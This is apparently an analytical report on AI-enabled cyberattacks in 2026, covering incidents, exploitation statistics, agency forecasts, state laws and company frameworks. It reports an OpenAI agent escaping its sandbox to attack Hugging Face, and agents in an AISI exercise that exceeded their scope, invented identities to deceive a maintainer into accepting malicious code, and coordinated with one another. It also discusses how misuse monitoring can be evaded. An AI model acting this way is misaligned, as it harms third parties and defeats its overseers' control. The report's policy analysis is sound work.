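In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without instructions from an attacker. *OpenAI-agent angrep flere enn først kjent* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that the agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and also attacked four other services. The title of an opinion column, *KI jukset seg til fasiten fordi døren stod åpen* (Nygård-Hansen, 2026), translates as "AI cheated its way to the answer key because the door stood open". If that is right, the agent broke in to do well on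 a task, but an opinion column is weak evidence of why it did so.

Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a closed AI model, but the model's safeguards prevented it from helping. The company then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help fend off the attack.

AISI has described its own incident, from the same month, in much more detail. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

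In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to persuade one of them to accept the code. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm.

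AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so this was not an escape like the Hugging Face incident. It had also set up some runs incorrectly, which led the agents to believe they couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. These errors don't fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended. AISI can't be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

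Tenable groups an AI system's escape from a safety test with the Taiwan attack because, it says, AI systems in both went beyond the boundaries their operators intended. That is true of the escape, but in the Taiwan attack the agents did roughly what their operators wanted. The difference matters because in malicious use, autonomy affects how far or how fast an attack goes, whereas in AISI's incident the aim was harmless and the harmful behaviour came from the agents' own choice of steps and targets. A script with a fixed order of steps would not have invented identities to deceive a stranger.

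The incidents have some bearing on misuse because they suggest that an attacker needn't spell out every harmful step, since a capable agent may find some of them without being told. But an agent that does unexpected things can also spoil an attack, as Unit 42's attacker discovered. A spy, for example, is unlikely to want an agent to post public messages inviting others to join in.

AISI's staff stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier. The malicious code stayed out of the software project because a maintainer, who was outside the agent's control, read the proposed change and refused it.

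## Aggregate statistics and expert assessments

Case reports cover only attacks that somebody discovered and chose to publish, so they can't show whether attacks have become more common or more harmful. Statistics that cover many attacks are more useful for measuring such trends. The clearest increase so far is in the number of software flaws that attackers exploit, which measures activity rather than harm.

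### Google's counts of exploited flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's vendor knows about it. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from monthly averages of eight in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026. If such flaws turned up independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur only about once in 37 years. They aren't independent, because one group may use several in the same campaign, but August's total was probably not just chance.

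A broader count, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), also includes flaws that attackers exploited after disclosure. Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives the total as 141 for the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 for the whole of 2025. That is two-thirds more per month. (Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the growth at almost 100%, presumably by comparing different periods.)

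Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", but its counts suggest that zero-days contributed too. If the rate of 11 a month held from January to July, attackers had exploited about 99 zero-days by the end of August, compared with 96 in all of 2025. Subtracting these from the totals gives a rough count of the other flaws.

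| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 | 67% |
| Zero-days | 8.0 | 12.4 | 55% |
| Others, by subtraction | 2.6 | 5.3 | about 100% |

By this calculation, attackers exploited already disclosed flaws twice as often, but zero-days account for about 60% of the overall increase. The subtraction is valid only if Google defined and dated flaws the same way in both counts.

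The distinction matters for automation because attackers who start from a published fix can more easily turn the work into a routine. Kelli Vanderlee of Google told Greig that attackers may find it easier or more efficient to have models analyse fixes than to look for new zero-days.

Neither count measures harm, since a flaw that attackers use against one ministry counts as much as one they use against a thousand companies. The totals also depend heavily on the counting rules. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, lists 674 exploited flaws for the same eight months, nearly five times Google's total. It combines several catalogues and dates each flaw by when a catalogue first listed it, not by when exploitation began, so an old flaw can enter the 2026 total. In the first week of September, attackers were still trying some flaws from 2017 and 2018 on decoy systems.

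### Did AI cause the increase?

Attackers' use of AI and the number of exploited flaws both rose in 2026. But the count includes a zero-day only if someone notices the attack, and defenders using AI may be noticing attacks they used to miss.

Vendors are also fixing flaws faster. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update. An attacker who has been saving a secret flaw may therefore use it before the vendor fixes it. In that case, AI would have caused the increase through its use by defenders.

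There was little direct evidence of AI-built zero-day exploits in the first months of the year. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first one it had identified and said it might have stopped the attackers from using the exploit. By then, attackers had exploited more than 40 zero-days, at a rate of 11 a month. AI may have helped with some of these without leaving any sign, but exploits that Google could recognise as AI-built can't explain the rise from eight to 11 a month.

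A better test would look at which types of flaw attackers exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers models especially good at finding errors in a program's logic that older scanning tools miss. If AI is driving exploitation, such errors should make up a growing share of exploited flaws. Google finds that AI is changing which flaws people discover, but many of those people are defenders.

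Even if AI caused the whole increase, the counts wouldn't show whether automation or autonomy was responsible. The order of events is weak evidence for the automation view. The August peak came three months before Google reported an attack that ran without people, roughly as that view predicts, but other campaigns had already run largely unattended by July.

### Breaches, speed and losses

Exploiting a flaw is only one way to break in. TechInformed cites figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, on break-ins it investigated in 2024. Attackers got in through exploits in 33% of cases, stolen credentials in 16% and phishing in 14%. If break-ins through exploits doubled and nothing else changed, the total would rise by only a third.

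The time from disclosure to exploitation is short, though it is less clear how much it has shrunk. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation begins within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Without a comparable earlier figure, this doesn't show a trend. Statistics that cover only flaws disclosed in a recent quarter can also exaggerate attackers' speed, because slower attackers haven't had time to act yet.

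Serious incidents in Britain were increasing before the large agent-driven campaigns of 2026. *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (2025) notes a 50% increase over a year in "highly significant" incidents, which seriously affect government, people or the economy. A further increase in 2026 would therefore not necessarily be due to AI. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* gives a more recent total, but it classifies attacks by who was behind them, not by whether they used AI.

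British officials' descriptions of the trend changed during the autumn. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On 3 November, experts still hadn't observed a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

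These statements are compatible, partly because "marked" is not quantified. Monthly disclosures had more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, so exploitation could rise by two-thirds, as it did in Google's count, and still grow more slowly than disclosures. AI-assisted attacks can also become more common without an increase in total attacks if existing attackers switch to AI tools.

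None of these figures measures losses, which may not follow the same trend. Victims of data extortion have been paying less often, so criminals could attack more organisations without earning more. The evidence up to early November is consistent with the sceptical view that AI will change attackers' methods more than their results. The rise since September is harder for sceptics to dismiss, but it would be stronger evidence if losses rose too.

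### Biases in the record

The statistics probably overrepresent careless attackers, as the case reports do, and also noisy ones. The NCSC finds that the software many attackers now use to run agents leaves obvious traces, though it warns that future versions may be stealthier. Noisy agents can make AI's share of detected attacks higher than its share of all attacks, but quiet attackers who use AI well may be missing from the statistics or counted as hackers who don't use AI.

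Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on data from Gemini use, Mandiant's investigations and its own research, but Google, like other AI developers, can't see how attackers use rival models. The group doesn't believe the attackers behind the AI-built exploit used Gemini, so it had to infer AI's role from the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. That inference seems reasonable, but the method would miss attackers who cleaned up their code, and it will work less well as models stop leaving such signs.

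Many of the figures come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they count, including Google and Rapid7. Government agencies have interests too. The NCSC's warning in November accompanied plans for a £70 million centre to find vulnerabilities and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive agents. However, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that basic security measures could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It would probably have left this out if it only wanted to frighten people.

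The biggest problem with the aggregate statistics may be the term "AI-enabled", which covers both a spy who has a chatbot translate an email and a criminal whose agents run for a day unattended. Cybersecurity Dive quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as saying we can assume that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, every attack is AI-enabled, and counting such attacks doesn't measure what AI contributed. To inform the dispute over autonomy, investigators would need to record which stages a machine carried out and how often a person reviewed its work.

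### What national agencies expect

On 22 June 2026, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, took the unusual step of publishing a warning together. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), the agencies expected advanced AI to increase cyber risk over the coming months.

The NCSC's annual review in November repeated the warning, and Horne described a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the review, the agency judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work at greater scale, but unlikely to change their goals. It also judges that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely"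 for a probability of roughly 80 to 90%.

The NCSC's latest statement, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, followed AISI's Zero Energy results on 1 December. Its central judgement, quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, is that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, particularly those without basic protections. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, and adds that AISI's test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

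This is a sensible reading of a test that had no security team, but it would be hard to prove wrong, because "a proportion" could mean 2% or 60%. The statement is more specific about timing, with a forecast that open models will reach comparable capability during 2027. It also says that organisations' risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are now probably out of date.

The NCSC's experts seem to disagree somewhat about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. The annual review states that defenders will keep a structural advantage because they can monitor and change the networks they control. But Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Both views can be right if defenders' advantage depends on work they haven't done yet, which the review more or less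 acknowledges. Chismon's reason is also consistent with the earlier argument that defenders can't remove human approval as quickly as criminals can.

The NCSC says that agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. Only learning from failures needs much autonomy. The NCSC also says that the agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability, so the improvement seems to come from how quickly and persistently the agents use them.

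Outsiders can't fully check these judgements. NCSC's assessment of the period to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, draws partly on classified intelligence. Agency assessments also usually give one agreed answer, whereas a structured forecast would show who answered, the exact question and how much the answers differed.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the two years to 2025. The 50% rise in highly significant incidents is consistent with this, but it could also have happened without AI. The NCSC set no threshold for the increase and proposed no way to isolate AI's effect. It also expected the threat to come from improved versions of existing methods, and that expectation has held up well, since most of the known agent-driven attacks used familiar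 techniques.

The NCSC's next forecast, which covered the period to 2027, was easier to test. The NCSC thought it highly likely that AI tools would enable more kinds of attacker to break into networks. This has clearly happened, as the beginner who breached at least 14 companies shows. Tech Monitor reports that, in the same assessment, the NCSC expected the time between disclosure and exploitation to shrink further. Google's account of attackers exploiting fixes more quickly supports that, though it doesn't show how much time they have saved.

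Statements about what attackers had not yet done went out of date much faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, stated that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported" (quoted in TechInformed). *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google said in April that fully agentic attacks had not been widely observed on a mass scale. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that in September Google still had not observed an attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish.

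| Date in 2026 | Statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Nobody had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack | Google reported one in November |
| April | Fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widespread | One hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites from late September |
| September | Google had not observed a fully autonomous end-to-end attack | Google reported one about two months later |

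These statements were probably accurate at the time. The first and third may still be true on a strict definition of "end-to-end", since Google's case may have covered only the early stages of an attack. But anyone who took them as predictions would have been badly wrong within months. AISI was also surprised. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the December results that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer, according to Constantin.

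In biology, by contrast, forecasters overestimated AI, predicting a large benefit that the Active Site trial didn't find. The trial tested physical work done with models from mid-2025, while the cyber results that surprised forecasters came from newer models working autonomously on computers. These results therefore don't show that experts generally underestimate or overestimate AI, and accurate forecasts about one kind of attack are little reason to trust the same forecaster about the other.

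## Laws, company frameworks and safeguards: where they place the danger

Legislators and AI companies have had to define dangerous attacks without better statistics, and several of their definitions reflect a position on whether the danger depends on autonomy. California's law requires autonomy for a cyberattack to count as a catastrophic risk, but not for help with a weapon to count as one.

### California and New York

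California's *SB 53* (2025) covers companies that train frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents, which include any harm that results from such a risk. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore largely determines what companies must prepare for and report.

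A risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
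- evade the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause of this definition can cover a model that answers a scientist's questions about a weapon, even if the scientist makes every decision. That fits the published evidence, which suggests that assistance is currently the greater danger with weapons. The cyber clause is based on the view that the danger comes from autonomy, so it excludes a model that gives a hacker equally expert help, as long as the hacker supervises the attack.

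The cyber clause compares the model's conduct to a human's crimes, treating the model as the perpetrator rather than the tool, so legislators may have been thinking mainly of AI that acts by itself. But the law's opening findings list AI-enabled hacking among the possible results of "both malicious uses and malfunctions". The clauses don't seem to cover attacks that people direct, and it isn't obvious that legislators intended this omission.

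New York copied California's definition of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same clauses in the same order, and *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the two definitions are identical. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

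The two states also differ in how easily they could change the oversight test. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new oversight office may recommend changes to any part of the act from 2028.

### The European code

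The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has no oversight test for cyberattacks. The code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies can follow it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, though this isn't conclusive proof.

The text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* defines the cyber risk as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". This includes making attacks much easier for newcomers or much more damaging, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities. The definition applies whether or not a person supervises, which is close to the automation view.

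Elsewhere, the code lists a model's ability to operate autonomously among the factors that can give rise to risk, along with the level of human oversight, access to tools, and how easily someone can run many copies at once. Companies should therefore consider autonomy when they assess a model, but an attack can still meet the definition without it.

The code also requires reporting at a lower level of harm. If a company's model directly or indirectly led to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days to send a first report, or two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The report must describe the chain of events and the model's role in it. Such reports could provide some of the information missing from the public statistics, although the code doesn't specifically require companies to record how often a person reviewed the model's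 work.

The code also requires companies to test a model with tools and software at least as effective as those the relevant misusers could build. GTG-1002's operators had built orchestration software to coordinate many copies of Claude, so a test of the model alone would have missed much of what GTG-1002 could do.

### Company thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its members have published frameworks that name advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It also finds it difficult to set thresholds for that risk and to test models against them. The three largest American developers have handled this differently.

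Google DeepMind has gradually removed autonomy from its cyber thresholds. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set two thresholds. A model reached the "cyber autonomy" level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and the "cyber enablement" level if it could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. People with limited expertise could already attack poorly defended organisations, but automation would make such attacks cheap enough to repeat at scale. Severe attacks required expertise at many stages, and the worry was that a model would help amateurs complete the difficult ones.

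Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) kept the autonomy level's name but redefined the level by cost. A model reached it by drastically reducing the cost of end-to-end attacks on poorly defended organisations, for example by fully automating them. A closely supervised agent could therefore reach the "autonomy" level if it made attacks cheap enough. The second level, now called uplift, required at least a tenfold reduction in the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks.

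The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single cyber level. A model reaches it if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Harm is closer to what people care about than cost or autonomy. But an outsider could at least try to check a tenfold reduction in cost, whereas whether harm reaches "severe scale" is mostly the company's judgement.

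OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its High level of cyber capability by automation and its Critical level by something closer to autonomy. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can develop exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

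OpenAI's models moved through these levels quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI linked its models' progress partly to their ability to work longer on their own, which makes brute-force attacks more practical. Eight months after that report, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) notes that OpenAI had rated its earlier systems no higher than High.

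OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a second definition, describing the cyber risk as enabling large-scale attacks, in almost the same words as the European code. This definition recognises the danger of models that assist attackers, but OpenAI reserves its highest capability rating for models that need little human help.

When GTG-1002 was active, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set formal thresholds for weapons but not for cyber operations, which it listed as a capability to investigate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a substantial rewrite of the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), combines recommendations for the whole industry with a safety roadmap and risk reports, and provides for outside review of those reports.

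GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. But legislators and at least one company moved in opposite directions on autonomy. California adopted its oversight test in September 2025, seven months after Google DeepMind redefined its autonomy level as a measure of cost.

### Applying the definitions to GTG-1002

GTG-1002 is a good test case because its agents did most of the work while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Suppose that the campaign had caused more than $1 billion in damage, that a court would treat it as a single incident, and that the Claude model involved was a frontier model under the state laws.

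| Definition | What it requires | Would GTG-1002 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Probably not |
| EU code | A model that enables large-scale sophisticated attacks | Probably |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 autonomy level | Full automation of attacks on poorly defended organisations | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Enough help to add expected harm at severe scale | Probably |
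| OpenAI, High | Removal of bottlenecks to scaling up operations | Arguably |
| OpenAI, Critical | Success without human intervention, or from only a broad goal | Not on this evidence |
| Anthropic, 2025 | No formal cyber threshold | There was nothing to meet |

The state laws don't define "meaningful", but people in this campaign picked the victims, spent between two and 20 minutes on the reviews for which Anthropic gives times, and caught some of Claude's false claims. That looks like supervision in the ordinary sense. The clause on evading control doesn't cover the campaign either, because Claude did what its users wanted, and they were the ones who deceived it.

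A lawyer could argue the opposite in two ways. The first is that "oversight" implies restraint, so an attacker who wants the attack to succeed can't provide it. But the clause also mentions "supervision", and a criminal can supervise a crime. The second is that each stretch of work between reviews counts as separate "conduct". The campaign as a whole had supervision, but the agents worked for one to six hours between some reviews, and some of those stretches may have had no oversight. This second argument seems stronger, but it would also apply to almost any agent that works for a few hours without review.

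The company thresholds concern what a model can do, not what happened in one attack. GTG-1002's operators approved each stage, but that doesn't prove the model needed their approval. Developers would have to test the model running without human operators before deciding it fell short of OpenAI's Critical level.

The September 2026 campaign against shopping sites probably passes the oversight test that GTG-1002 fails, because its agents apparently had no supervision after launch. But with about 100 breaches, the damage would have had to average $10 million per company to reach $1 billion. If both campaigns had caused that much damage, California would probably have classed only the shopping-site campaign as a catastrophic risk.

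### Should a cyber rule depend on autonomy?

One argument for the oversight test is that the developer's responsibility should depend on whether a person directs the attack. Criminal law already covers a person who does, and it seems odd to hold the developer of a tool responsible for that person's decision. But if nobody directs the attack, there may be no one who intended the particular harm, and the developer is often best placed to prevent it.

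This argument works well for incidents like the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, which nobody wanted. It works less well for malicious use, because someone starts the attack even if nobody supervises it. The hacker who directed agents at more than 1,200 websites and then ignored them is just as responsible as if he or she had kept watching.

A better argument for the oversight test is that it keeps the rule narrow. If nearly all attackers now use AI in some way, every very large attack might count as an AI incident under a rule without that test. Hackers and legitimate testers also ask for much the same expert help, so a cyber clause modelled on the weapons clause would cover a common use of these models. A rule about unsupervised attacks gives developers something more definite to look for.

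But the definition already requires that the model contribute materially to the harm and that the harm exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. No known agent-driven campaign is reported to have come close to either threshold, so removing the oversight test would add few incident reports at present. It would mainly affect the risks that companies have to assess in advance.

The main objection to the test is that an attacker who approves every step without reading may escape it. The word "meaningful" might exclude such approvals, but then someone has to determine how carefully the attacker read each request. Timing could help, since a person who approves hundreds of complicated requests within two seconds each is probably not reading them. A developer can see the timing if the approvals pass through its own product, but not if they happen in software the attacker wrote.

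A developer could also build approval requests into its agent and then argue that every attack carried out with that agent had human oversight. That would weaken the rule where developers have the most influence.

The test also leaves out harmful attacks in which the model never had much freedom. The cyber clause would not cover the early 2026 firewall attack, in which the attacker ran the AI-written tools personally, however much damage it did. A better rule would probably cover cyberattacks to which a model contributes materially and treat lack of oversight as increasing the risk. The damage threshold would keep the rule's scope narrow. The European code is already fairly close to this.

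The gap may matter less in practice because large developers' frameworks already cover attacks that people direct, and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for later ones. But the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so it is unclear whether the duty extends to parts of a framework that go beyond that definition. A company can also rewrite its framework, as Google DeepMind has done several times.

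### Watching requests, accounts and sequences

Developers can block misuse by judging each request as it arrives, but many steps in an attack look like ordinary security work. That is probably why the agents rarely objected in the beginner's campaign that OALABS reconstructed.

Examining an account's requests together can reveal an attacker who would be missed if each request were examined separately. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that a particular account makes requests of a kind twice as common in attacks as in legitimate work. One such request raises the probability that the account is malicious to only about one in 50,000. If each request is independent evidence, ten raise the probability to about 1%, and 17 raise it above 50%.

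The requests aren't independent. Someone a company has hired to test its security may make the same requests in the same order as a criminal, so seeing more requests won't help distinguish the two. The difference is whether the target gave permission, and the requests don't show that.

Refusals and account monitoring can reinforce each other. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, that each needs one request to get past the model's cyber safeguards, and that attempts are independent. At the refusal rates OpenAI reports, an attacker would on average receive about 344 refusals from GPT-6 Astra (91.5%) and 46 from GPT-5.6 Sol (59%). An account that collects hundreds of refusals is easy to notice, even if the model eventually gives in. (A real attack would produce fewer, since many of its steps look harmless.)

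Anthropic discovered both the 2025 data extortion case and GTG-1002 by monitoring activity on its own service. But it found GTG-1002 only after a handful of intrusions had succeeded, so monitoring limited the harm rather than preventing it.

Outsiders uncovered at least five other campaigns, and attackers used Claude in at least three of them. We can't calculate a detection rate from this, because developers don't publish every account they close and may also have noticed some of these attackers. But the beginner completed hundreds of sessions and breached at least 14 companies, which suggests that monitoring was far from reliable at the time.

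Stolen accounts make the problem harder because the attacker inherits a legitimate user's history. Attackers can also split a chain of attacks between models from different companies. The firewall attacker used at least two commercial models, and neither developer could see the whole plan from its own records.

Account monitoring should work best against the most automated attacks, because more of the chain passes through the developer's service. A skilled attacker who asks a model about two difficult steps and does the rest by hand reveals very little, as does a trained scientist who needs only a few answers to make a weapon. With such people, a developer can't rely on finding a suspicious sequence of requests and has to depend more on refusing the few that matter.

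### Restricted access and faster patching

Developers can't tell from a request whether a user has permission, so some check users in advance. In September, Google released a general model to everyone but limited its cyber version to vetted defenders, according to *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026). Google DeepMind's framework lists user verification as a possible safeguard, along with monitoring and action against accounts.

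There is little evidence yet on how well restricting access works. The criminal who attacked AI companies to reach an unreleased Claude model never got it, which is mildly encouraging. But other attackers have stolen ordinary access, and each vetted organisation adds accounts that attackers would want to steal.

Restricting access also gives defenders only limited time. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, defenders have roughly that long before similar capabilities become available to anyone. The benefit depends on how many flaws they find and repair in those months.

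The case reports contain better evidence for patching. Software updates defeated many of the firewall attacker's attempts, and the agent in Unit 42's recorded session found few installations still running vulnerable versions. This defence didn't depend on whether a person or an agent chose the next step.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, as Google's November case showed. By Rapid7's figures, a company that takes a week to install each fix would be late for most of the flaws that attackers use, although attackers may not have reached that company yet. Automation makes that less likely by letting them try more targets in the same week.

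The number of fixes is a problem in itself. Suppose 1% of newly disclosed flaws affect a company and each fix needs half an hour of testing. Testing would take about 25 hours a month at January 2026's rate of disclosure, and 54 at August's. The company could save that time by installing updates automatically, but it would risk installing a bad one.

### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards require the developer to stay between the model and the user. With an open-weight model, the developer has no user account to monitor or close. Patching and the target's other defences still work.

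The state laws don't exempt open-weight models. Both define deploying a model to include making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which describes an open release quite well. But the laws don't cover models below the computing threshold, and many of their duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

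That future may already have arrived for cyberattacks. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3 performed about as well on The Last Ones as a closed model from February 2026. So a model "behind the frontier" in summer 2026 was probably better at such attacks than any model available when SB 53 became law.

Open-weight models also weaken the case for safeguards on closed ones. The European code exempts a model from its security requirements, which are meant to prevent theft, if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little. Google DeepMind goes further and may consider other companies' models when deciding whether its safeguards against misuse are adequate. It reasons that if a similarly capable public model has few safeguards, releasing another model probably adds little risk.

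That reasoning is fair for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. It also holds only if attackers would readily switch to the unprotected model. The hackers in Cisco's collection of logs mostly used closed models, though open ones existed, perhaps because the closed models were better or easier to use. California's law is stricter in one respect. It excludes information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere only if the other source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore can't treat dangerous answers as harmless just because an open-weight model would give them too.

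People who want to limit open releases can point out that nobody can recall the copies if a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. Supporters of open release reply that defenders need models they can run on their own machines, adapt to their own systems and use without asking a company's permission.

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 supports them, since a closed model's safeguards hindered the company's defence and an open-weight model helped. A defender who wants to understand an attack presumably has to show the model the attacker's code and commands, so the request looks much like an attacker's.

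Even a fairly accurate safeguard can refuse many defenders. Suppose legitimate security requests outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to one, and a model refuses 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones. It then refuses about 56 legitimate requests for every malicious one it stops. This may be acceptable if most of those users only lose a few minutes, but a company in the middle of an intrusion can lose a lot while it looks for another model.

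Vetting could ease that problem if defenders apply before they need help. Large companies with security teams will probably do so. A small charity may not know such a programme exists until after a break-in, and an open-weight model may then be the only capable one that will help it. That model will also help attackers, so restricting it would protect the charity from some attacks but leave it with less help in responding to others.
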